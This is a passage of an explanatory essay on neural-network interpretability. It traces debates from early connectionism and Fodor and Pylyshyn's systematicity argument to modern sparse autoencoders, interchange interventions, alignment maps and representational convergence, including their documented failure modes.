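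István Berkeley gave the clearest example in a later paper of his own, *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?*, which describes a hidden unit with three bands of 192 problems each. The unit's average activity was 0.03 when the first premise used "or", 0.11 when it used "if ... then" and 0.82 when it used "not both ... and", which makes it easy to interpret. Berkeley argued from such cases that Smolensky's subsymbols might not be so different from symbols, and even that there was a prima facie case for calling connectionist networks symbolic systems. But he also noted that this unit was not typical. In another unit, one band held 456 of the 576 problems, which had no property in common, while the problems in each of the other bands shared complicated properties.

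Michael Dawson, one of the 1995 researchers, thought Berkeley had gone too far. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* (Piercey and Dawson, 1999) replied that in most networks of this kind the bands don't stand for anything a symbolic theory would have a symbol for. Piercey and Dawson trained such a network on a version of Hinton's task with six families. Two of its six hidden units recorded which family the question was about, and the other four together picked out a person.

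Suppose the question asks for the father of a certain woman in the middle generation. One unit falls into a band that covers questions about either of her parents. Another falls into a band for all male relatives. A third falls into a band that covers the spouses of one couple in the oldest generation as well as the parents of two people in the middle one, a combination nobody has a word for. Each unit narrows the answer down, but they identify the father only in combination. This is very close to what Smolensky had described, even though each band has an exact description.

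### Composition and superposition

Principal component analysis produces directions at right angles to each other, so it can find at most 70 directions for 70 units. This limit mattered little in the 1990s. A network that represents more properties than it has units must give them directions that are not all at right angles, and the method will blend the properties together.

In *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023), Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the old term "distributed" had covered two different things. Olah explained the difference with coloured shapes, an example that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe had devised in 1989. The example has four colours and four shapes, and its neurons (another word for units) are either on or off.

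| Code | Neurons needed | What is on for a green square |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One neuron for "green square" |
| Compositional | 8 | One neuron for "green" and one for "square" |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary combination, such as the first and third neurons |

Olah thought the compositional and dense codes differ in kind, not just in how distributed they are. The compositional code spreads an object over several neurons, but each neuron still has one meaning, so learning something about green squares can carry over to green circles. In the dense code, all sixteen objects share the same four neurons, which is the most extreme form of superposition. This uses fewer neurons, but a later unit that only adds up its inputs usually can't pick out everything green.

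Composition and superposition also draw on the same limited set of activation patterns. Four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. If features can occur in any combination, *n* features need 2ⁿ patterns, so four neurons can represent only four features, but they can represent sixteen if only one is ever present at a time. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart had credited distributed codes with both great capacity and sensible generalisation. On Olah's account, capacity comes from superposition and generalisation from composition, and more of one generally means less of the other.

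A mixture, such as Thorpe's fourth code, is possible when features combine but few are present at once. In such a code, neurons A and B together might represent green, and D and E together might represent square. Each neuron responds to several colours or several shapes, so it is hard to interpret by itself, but "A plus B" has a clear meaning. In a network whose neurons take a range of values, such a sum is a direction in the space of their activations.

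### Five features in two dimensions

A small example shows what goes wrong when too many features are present. Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activities define a plane, and represents five features as arrows in that plane. Each arrow has length 1, and they are spaced 72 degrees apart like the points of a star. The network represents several features at once by adding their arrows, and it reads a feature by measuring how far the total extends along that feature's arrow.

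If only one feature is active, its measured value is 1. Its two neighbours have values of cos 72° = 0.31, and the other two have values of cos 144° = −0.81. A threshold of 0.5 correctly classifies all five as active or inactive, so two neurons have stored five features.

When two features 144 degrees apart are active, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the absent feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The threshold then gives the wrong answer for all three. A better method of reading the features would not help, because the two arrows add up to the arrow between them scaled by 0.62, so the network is in the same state as if the absent feature were weakly present.

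Five of the ten pairs fail in this way, while the five pairs of neighbours are read correctly. How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more will be active in 81% of cases. If each is present one time in twenty, this happens in about 2% of cases. When features are this sparse, a network may do well to accept the errors in exchange for three extra features. Elhage and colleagues confirmed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where tiny networks trained on sparse features arranged five of them in this pentagon, but stored only two when the features were common.

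Language seems well suited to this arrangement because a model may need to represent chess openings, Portuguese verbs and the chemistry of soap, but rarely all in the same sentence.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and only a few are active at a time, they should be recoverable from the activations alone. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do this. Barez and colleagues note that these autoencoders build on decades of research into sparse coding, some of it from neuroscience.

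The researcher runs a language model on a great deal of text and records its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. Each activation is a vector *x* with perhaps several thousand numbers. The autoencoder first turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths,

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ),

where *W*ₑ and *b*ₑ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild the original vector as a sum of directions, one for each feature:

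*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*.

The directions *d*ᵢ all have length 1 and make up what researchers call the dictionary, and *b* is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second adds a penalty of λ for each unit of feature strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy the vector using thousands of meaningless features at once. The directions have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. People or another language model then label each feature based on the passages where it is strongest.

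In the pentagon, when two features 144 degrees apart are active, the autoencoder can rebuild the vector perfectly either from both of them, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ, or from the inactive feature between them, with a penalty of 0.62λ. The lower penalty favors the inactive feature, which is the wrong answer. Sparse autoencoders can therefore work only if such pairs are rarely active together.

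### How much the features capture

In 2023, Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract thousands of features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and most of the features were far easier to interpret than the neurons. By mid-2024, the method also worked on models with billions of parameters. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) had 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

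A harder test is to replace part of a model with its features and see whether it still works. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using a method related to the sparse autoencoder that approximates what each layer's small network does. With features in place of all those networks, the model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same about half the time. To analyse a particular prompt, the researchers had to add back what the features missed as uninterpreted error terms.

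The error that sparse autoencoders leave when reconstructing a network's activations is partly systematic. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of this error from the original activation, and that large autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as small ones. Larger autoencoders do reduce the error, but these results suggest that something in the method's assumptions is also wrong.

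### Splitting, absorption and curved features

One fault of sparse autoencoders is that the features they find depend on the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, a single feature often splits into several narrower ones. A feature for a kind of encoded text, for example, becomes separate features for its digits and its letters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues tested whether this splitting ends at a natural set of basic features by training a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Features from a large dictionary can thus be compounds of simpler ones, while small dictionaries leave some out, so the number of features in a model is partly the researcher's choice.

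Absorption is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on a feature's label. Chanin and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using features for the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" but failed to activate on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed that information. The loss function encourages this. Since "short" always starts with S, using one feature to cover both facts gives a lower loss than using two. A person who checked only the passages where the first feature was active would find words beginning with S and miss the exception.

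Some properties take more than one direction to represent. Engels and colleagues showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025) that language models place the days of the week around a circle, and the months around another. The models use these circles to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. A dictionary of separate directions can have a feature for each day, but it leaves out the circle that makes the arithmetic possible. Related problems arise with structure in general, since a list of active features may not record which items go together.

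In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed splitting and absorption among the main failures of sparse autoencoders, along with features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed.

### Units against directions

Smolensky was mostly right about units. Some single units have clear meanings, and Barez and colleagues mention work from 2015 and 2016 that found units in recurrent networks for quotation marks, brackets and line length. But these were exceptions picked out from many others, like the vowel unit in NETtalk. The heavily mixed neurons that Korznikov and colleagues found in a dense layer are more typical.

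Arora and colleagues found that a computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features, which is a reason not to dismiss neurons. But sparsity concerns how many parts a description needs, and a short list of neurons may still be hard to put into words.

The conceptual unit hypothesis has held up better for directions than it did for units. Many directions in a large model have meanings close to those of a word or short phrase, and Smolensky's account gave little reason to expect so many. He thought of concepts as complex patterns that an analyst could usually relate to one another only approximately, whereas a direction is about the simplest pattern possible, a fixed weighting of the neurons. He was more accurate in predicting that any description at the level of concepts would be incomplete or imprecise, which fits well with the unexplained third of the activations in Claude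 3 Sonnet.

The Dreyfuses' objection also still applies, though in a form they didn't foresee. They expected the interpretation of a unit to change whenever the network learned something new. With a sparse autoencoder, training a larger dictionary can change the interpretation even though the network stays the same.

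## How to tell whether a reading of a network is right

The features that researchers find in a network depend partly on their methods, so anyone who names a feature needs some way to check the name. This is harder in a network than in a symbolic program, for a reason that Fodor and Pylyshyn gave in 1988.

### Labels and symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two small machines that infer "A" from "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" that excites another node labelled "A". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape and applies a rule that derives "P" from "P and Q".

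1. What the connectionist machine does depends only on how activity flows along its connections.
2. The labels are not part of those connections, so the machine goes through the same states whatever anyone writes beside its nodes.
3. What the classical machine does depends on the form of the expressions on its tape. If the expressions change, so does the behaviour, and even swapping one expression for a synonym alters the course of the computation.
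4. A property of a label is therefore no evidence that the node has that property. The label "A&B" contains the label "A", but the first node does not contain the second.

They added that the argument still holds if each node is really a pattern over many units, so it also covers the directions that sparse autoencoders find. One recent feature is labeled "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". The feature may not have separate parts for the future and for deadlines, as the label does, and changing the label would not affect how the model runs.

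Classical machines differ less from neural networks than they seem to, because people attach the meaning in both. If a programmer consistently renames every symbol in a classical machine, so that each A becomes a Z, the machine still does the same thing. MYCIN's inferences would have been the same if its English templates had called every organism a vegetable. But the builder of a classical machine designs its expressions to fit their intended meaning, whereas someone who labels a trained network has to guess the meaning afterwards.

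### Testing a label by intervention

Researchers today usually reply that a label can still imply predictions, which they can test by changing the network's internal states. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. The state behind the refusal might represent toxicity, or only the mention of certain demographic groups, which often accompanies toxicity. Both labels could fit the same examples, but a model that relies on mentions of those groups will refuse the wrong requests in new situations.

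A common test is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies one internal state from the source run into the base run. If the researcher has labeled that state correctly, the output should change as it would in an algorithm where the variable with that label took its value from the source input.

In the hand-made exclusive-or network from earlier, with 1, 1 as the base and 1, 0 as the source, copying the AND unit's value from the source run turns the unit off, which, as before, changes the output from 0 to 1. The label "both inputs are on" predicts this change. The label "the first input is on" would wrongly predict no change, because the first input is on in both runs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

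The labels still have no effect on the network, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said, but one label has passed a test that the other failed.

### How automatic labels score

Large dictionaries have too many features for people to label, so language models label them instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 200 features from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. As with the neurons of the sparse story model, a language model used each label to predict which passages would activate the feature. Its average accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for chance.

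However, the researchers also tested autoencoders that had learned much less. One version let each feature's direction move only a little from its random starting point, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (an angle of at most about 37 degrees). The labels for these features scored 0.88. Another version fixed at random which activations would trigger each feature, and about 30% of the features still had labels that scored above 0.7.

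They also tested whether features could be used to edit what a model says. For the sentence "Paris is in France", they replaced some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on this test, and autoencoders with nearly random directions reached 0.78 at one setting.

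However, the nearly random directions are less random than they sound, because a direction can stay within the limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to its starting point. With the directions fixed completely, the editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training therefore improves the features, but by much less than the high scores of ordinary autoencoders might suggest.

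Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features an autoencoder should find. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations well using the wrong features.

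Steering, which strengthens a feature to push a model's output towards a concept, had already given disappointing results. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked better, and that sparse autoencoders were not competitive with other methods.

### Labels for an untrained network

A stricter test is to compare the reading with one of a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained sparse autoencoders on the results. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels for the autoencoders' features scored about as well as those for the trained original. The gap was wider in smaller models.

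Many of these labels were probably correct. A transformer gives each token the same starting vector every time it occurs, and random weights can preserve that information. A feature in a random network can therefore respond reliably to the word "Tuesday", and a label naming that word will predict the feature's activity very well. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

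A label of this kind correctly describes what turns a feature on but shows nothing about what the network has learned. To separate the two, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, where more abstract features should be. In random models it stayed low.

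Entropy can't replace the label score, because a feature that responds to eight unrelated words has the same entropy as one that responds to eight words for sadness. The runs with a fresh vector for every token had high entropy throughout, although their features meant nothing. Running the same analysis on a random network is a better safeguard, and the main extra work is a second round of computing. This comparison can show whether the trained network's scores as a whole differ from the random network's, but it can't show which of the trained network's labels to believe.

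### Many explanations for one network

Two conflicting labels can also both pass their tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive or. It had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for them to examine every possible circuit.

They first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, and found 85 such circuits that made no errors. They then read the units in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive or and searching for groups of units that matched each one perfectly under interchange interventions. Exclusive or can be computed in several ways, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or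 the second without the first". They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had only one. Searching the whole of a full-sized network was impossible, but the last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

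Some of these explanations are probably artefacts of the test. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, so a circuit could pass even if the full network never relied on it, the same fault Drori found in pruning. They suggest stricter criteria, which require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and show that what it leaves out makes no difference. These criteria should rule out many of the 45,543 explanations, but one that covers every state may be too long to be useful. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

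They also consider the reply that uniqueness does not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. They note that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different things and make identical predictions. The comparison fits circuits poorly, because explanations that place a circuit in different parts of a network usually predict different effects from damaging a particular unit. Further experiments can therefore often decide between them. If the network contains two working copies of the same mechanism, both explanations are right. But experiments need to do more than match outputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under intervention does not by itself show where in the network each variable is represented.

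### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Interchange interventions are harder when a variable is spread over many units, because there is no single unit to swap. In that case, researchers train a reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert the activations into a new set of variables. They swap one of these variables and convert the result back into activations. This method, called distributed alignment search, usually restricts the map to rotations or similar linear functions.

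Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, it can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task. Without a restriction on the map, the method therefore shows nothing. The proof assumes that no two inputs produce the same hidden state, that some hidden state produces each possible output, and that the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.

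Roughly, the map can carry out the algorithm itself. Because each input produces a unique hidden state, the map can in effect look up the input from that state, then substitute a new hidden state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. John Kolen raised a related worry in the 1990s, that the machine an observer finds in a recurrent network depends partly on the observer's choices.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Language models with random weights could not do the task at all, but with a powerful non-linear map they matched the algorithm 100% of the time.

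The theorem doesn't apply if only linear maps are allowed, and in these experiments the linear scores rose roughly in step with the model's real ability. But a linear map can find only what the network stores linearly. In a small network that compared two pairs of inputs, linear maps did much worse at the third layer, even though the results of the comparisons were still there and non-linear maps could find them.

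It is unclear how often this matters in language models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model, though small recurrent networks had them. But most researchers had been searching with linear tools, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that such variables are rare.

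Testing a reading on new cases helps guard against error without assuming anything about linearity. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. If the map had captured how the model tracks the order of names, it should have worked with the new names too. For this test, researchers need enough varied examples to hold some back, and they must decide which differences ought not to matter.

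A year later, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also mislead. Its example is a hypothetical model that chooses between "is" and "are" based on whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The model also records the subject's gender, but nothing later in the model uses it. Suppose the gender coordinate is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the number coordinate is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A sentence about a man is then at (−2, −1), and one about a woman is at (2, −1).

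Now a researcher swaps values along the diagonal between the two coordinates. Moving the man's sentence to the woman's value on that diagonal adds (2, 2), which gives (0, 1). The number coordinate is now plural, so the model outputs "are", and it appears to use gender to select the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a diagonal a parasite feature, because it joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They found such features in real models tested on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

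The mistake in the imaginary case is easy to detect, because the model still outputs "is" if we replace "man" with "woman" in the sentence. Real cases can be harder, because two properties may vary together in the test sentences. The example shows that the modern reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn needs a further condition. A label should predict what turns a feature on and what changing the feature does, but the two should also be connected when the network runs normally.

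### Positions in a state space

Philosophers also disputed whether anyone could say that two networks represent the same thing. Paul Churchland proposed that a state's content is its position in a space with one dimension for each unit. "Dog" would mean what it does because its pattern of activity lies near the pattern for "wolf" and far from the pattern for "teapot".

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this could not work for different brains. Two people have different numbers of neurons with different connections, so the dimensions of their spaces do not match. A position at (0.2, 0.9) in one network is neither the same as nor different from a position at (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) in another until someone specifies which dimensions correspond.

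In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered by comparing the distances between patterns instead of the patterns' positions. For each network, they measured the distance between its patterns for every pair of items, then calculated how well the two networks' lists of distances correlated. Suppose network A has two units and represents red at (0, 0), orange at (3, 0) and blue at (0, 4). Network B has three units and represents red at (0, 0, 0), orange at (2, 0, 0) and blue at (1, 2, 2).

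| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in B with "red" and "blue" exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Red and blue | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Orange and blue | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The distances in A differ from their average by −1, 0 and 1, and those in B differ from theirs by −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The correlation is

*r* = (2/3 + 0 + 1/3) / √(2 × 2/3) = 0.87.

Nobody had to match a dimension in A to one in B. Labels now also matter, because exchanging "red" and "blue" in network B changes the correlation to −0.87. But exchanging "red" and "orange" doesn't change the correlation, because both are equally far from blue in network B.

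According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laakso and Cottrell found strong similarity between networks with different structures that had learned the same task, and Churchland took this as an answer to the first objection. Fodor and Lepore's second objection was that similarity can't supply what a theory of meaning needs, such as what a word refers to and when a sentence is true. Francisco Calvo Garzón added in 2003 that two people know very different things about their grandmothers, so their patterns for "grandmother" should differ greatly. Networks that learn the same task from the same examples avoid this problem, so they are a rather easy test.

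### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when some learn from text and others from pictures. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis and reported that measured similarity increased with scale.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of this increase came from how similarity was measured. With many common measures, two unrelated networks appear more similar if they have more dimensions relative to the number of items compared. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to produce a close match by chance.

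They correct for this by shuffling the items in one network, so that its pattern for "dog" might be paired with the other network's pattern for "teapot", and measuring the similarity again. They repeat this many times and count the original similarity only if it is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. With the three colours, two of the six ways to assign their names in network B give a correlation of 0.87, so even a score that high would come up by chance one time in three.

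After this correction, the trend towards similar overall structure largely disappeared, but items still tended to have the same neighbours in different models. If "wolf" and "puppy" are the nearest items to "dog" in one model, they tend to be near it in another, even though the distances do not match. Chance has little effect on this measure, because with 1,001 items, two unrelated networks should share on average only 1% of each item's ten nearest neighbours.

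*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local agreement and global disagreement is hard to interpret. But the result still favours a weaker version of Churchland's view. Large models seem to represent the same things as alike, but they are much less consistent in exactly where they place each one. This matters for Laakso and Cottrell's method because it depends on distances. Their networks were small, so the number of dimensions probably did little to inflate their results.

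### The same data, a different seed

Agreement about neighbours does not imply agreement about features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. When they extracted about 131,000 features from one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between seeds. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more stable across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of features active.

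Korznikov and colleagues offer a possible reason why different starting points lead to different dictionaries. They noticed that the autoencoder's loss stops falling early, while many directions are still close to their random starting values. If small adjustments to random directions are enough to rebuild the activations, the dictionary will depend on where training began.

NETtalk's hidden units also failed to match between training runs, but those runs produced different networks. Paulo and Belrose studied a single network, so the mismatch came entirely from the tool they used to read it. A feature that the tool finds under only one seed may still have an accurate label and a real effect on the output. But a researcher who finds no feature for a concept such as deception has learned little about whether the model represents that concept, because another seed might have produced such a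 feature.

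## Systematicity: whether understanding one sentence brings its relatives

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the point about labels as a preliminary to their main argument, which starts from the fact that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity. In general, anyone who can think or understand *aRb*, that *a* stands in some relation *R* to *b*, can also think or understand *bRa*.

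Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book. A traveller could memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't know every word of their language, but they don't have gaps of this kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought animals were systematic too. They were prepared to bet that any animal that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

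### The argument

1. Thought is systematic.
2. In a classical system, the representation of "John loves the girl" contains parts that stand for John, loving and the girl, and each part contributes about the same meaning wherever it occurs. A system that can build this expression already has what it needs to build "the girl loves John".
3. Nothing in the design of a network requires this. One network may have states for both thoughts and another may have a state for only one of them.
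4. A network therefore explains systematicity only if it has reusable parts and operations that respond to them, in which case it is a way of implementing a classical system.

The same reasoning applies to inference. If a mind infers "P" from "P and Q and R" by operating on the premise's form, it should also infer "P" from "P and Q". In a network with a separate node for each premise, nothing links the two inferences. Fodor and Pylyshyn remarked that such a network might simplify premises with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six, or only the premises it had acquired on a Tuesday.

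The second premise requires words to keep their meaning from one sentence to the next. Smolensky doubted that they keep exactly the same meaning. He expected a network to represent coffee differently in "can with coffee" and "man with coffee", and the two representations to share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the inference that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, which follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Nobody had said what kind of resemblance would be enough for such an inference to hold.

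The systematicity challenge is compatible with networks behaving systematically, since a network that implements a classical system can be as systematic as anyone likes. But whether a system handles related sentences is a separate question from whether it has a structure that explains why it does. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) illustrate this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* with a language that has only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A lookup table with four entries handles this language perfectly, but it doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four sentences, because anyone could delete one entry without affecting the rest.

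### What an inspector should find

The argument implies a prediction about a network's internal states. If the network handles "John loves the girl" and related sentences for the reason a classical system does, some state that stands for John should occur when it processes each sentence about him and affect what it does with that sentence. If no such constituents exist, the network's success is unexplained, and an inspector has little reason to expect it to handle the next related sentence as well as the last.

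Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a network that represents "John loves the girl" by turning on three features, "John as agent", "loves" and "the girl as patient". If each feature is a single unit of meaning without parts, "John as agent" is no more closely related to "John as patient" than it is to "has a handle". An investigator could therefore label every feature correctly and still not know whether the network can represent "The girl loves John".

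### Structure without separate pieces

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that a representation can have parts in two ways. The parts of a classical expression are all present, like the words in a printed sentence, which he called concatenative compositionality. In what he called functional compositionality, a system blends the parts so that none survives intact, but some reliable process can recover them. Such a representation has structure even though someone who inspects it won't find the parts.

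David Chalmers showed that a network can use such structure. In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) describes training a network to compress three words, each coded on 13 units, into a single pattern on 13 units, and then to rebuild the words from it. The compressed pattern could itself take the place of a word, so the network could encode phrases inside phrases. It learned to encode 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and 125 passive ones, such as "Michael is loved by John".

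A second network then learned to convert the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive form. After training on 75 pairs, it got the other 50 right, and it did equally well converting passives to actives. It made these conversions without extracting "John" or "Michael" from the pattern, which a classical program would have to do. Chalmers pointed out that a network that had only memorised the 75 pairs would have done no better than chance on the rest.

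The weakness is the encoder, which had been trained on all 250 sentences. According to *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, Chalmers noted that it generalised poorly when he trained it on only a random sample. The same paper attributes this to the way he coded the words, and reports perfect generalisation with a different code.

Chalmers's experiment is mainly about structure, but it also shows why networks are hard to inspect. Someone searching those 13 numbers for a reusable "John" might not find one, even though the network responds correctly to who loves whom. Chalmers could show that the information was there because he had trained a decoder along with the encoder, whereas someone studying a language model usually has to build the decoder afterwards.

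### Possible or necessary

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a theory has to explain why minds must be systematic, not just show that a network can be. They argued that the same design would equally allow a network that represents *aRb* if and only if it represents the last of the Mohicans.

Chalmers replied that a brain wired slightly differently might also be unsystematic. In his view, a full connectionist explanation would identify a property that makes any network that has it systematic, and then show that normal development produces that property. He thought connectionists had found such properties but could not yet explain how they develop.

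He also found a gap in the original argument. If it proved that no network can have representations with structured meanings, it would rule them out even in a network wired to run a classical program, which everyone agrees has them. He traced the error to the step from single nodes to patterns over many units. Fodor and Pylyshyn had observed that a distributed representation can lack meaningful parts, but they needed to show that every such representation must lack them.

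Kenneth Aizawa argued that neither connectionism nor the classical theory meets the demand for necessity. His *Explaining Systematicity* (1997) compared the dispute with episodes in the history of science, one of which Phillips (2007) describes in a review of Aizawa's later book on the subject. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, could accommodate this only by adding circles for the purpose, whereas in Copernicus's it follows from the positions of the planets and the Earth. Connectionism has the same problem as Ptolemy's astronomy, because it needs an added assumption to rule out unsystematic networks. The classical theory has this problem too, because people can write unsystematic classical grammars.

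Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of a grammar that allows *a* only in the first position of a three-part relation, and *b* and *c* only in the other two. It would permit "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". But they argue that someone has to write such a rule deliberately, so classical systems are systematic by default.

This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original claim. A default only makes systematicity the easiest outcome, and training might do the same for networks if reusable parts are the most efficient way to fit large amounts of text. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

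### How new is a new sentence?

Connectionists usually tested their networks on sentences absent from training. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, pointed out that some of these sentences are much more novel than others, and distinguished three levels of novelty.

| Level | What the learner can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | New combinations of words that have all appeared in the same positions before | "Mary loves John", after "Mary loves Jim" and "Jim loves John" |
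| Quasi | Also sentences within sentences, if each word has appeared in the same position in a simple sentence | "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", after "Jane saw Tom" |
| Strong | Words in positions where they have never appeared | "Tom saw Jane", when "Tom" has only ever been an object |

He argued that people are strongly systematic. A child at the zoo who hears "this is an otter" may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, without ever having heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

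He then examined a network by Mark St. John and James McClelland that identified who did what in simple sentences. Ten nouns, ten verbs, and active and passive forms gave 2,000 possible sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and got 97% of the other 250 right. But each noun fills a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. A noun would be absent from that position in training only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if the choice was random. Hadley concluded that the experiment had tested only weak systematicity.

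Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, set a harder test. Their network had to rewrite "if A then B" as "not A, or B", and vice versa. With the letters *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, there were 288 such inferences. They trained the network on the 126 that did not contain *s* and tested it on the 162 that did. It got every one right in all five runs, each starting from different random weights. In another experiment, the training formulas had *s* only to the right of a connective, and the network again made no mistakes when *s* appeared on the left. This met Hadley's standard for strong systematicity.

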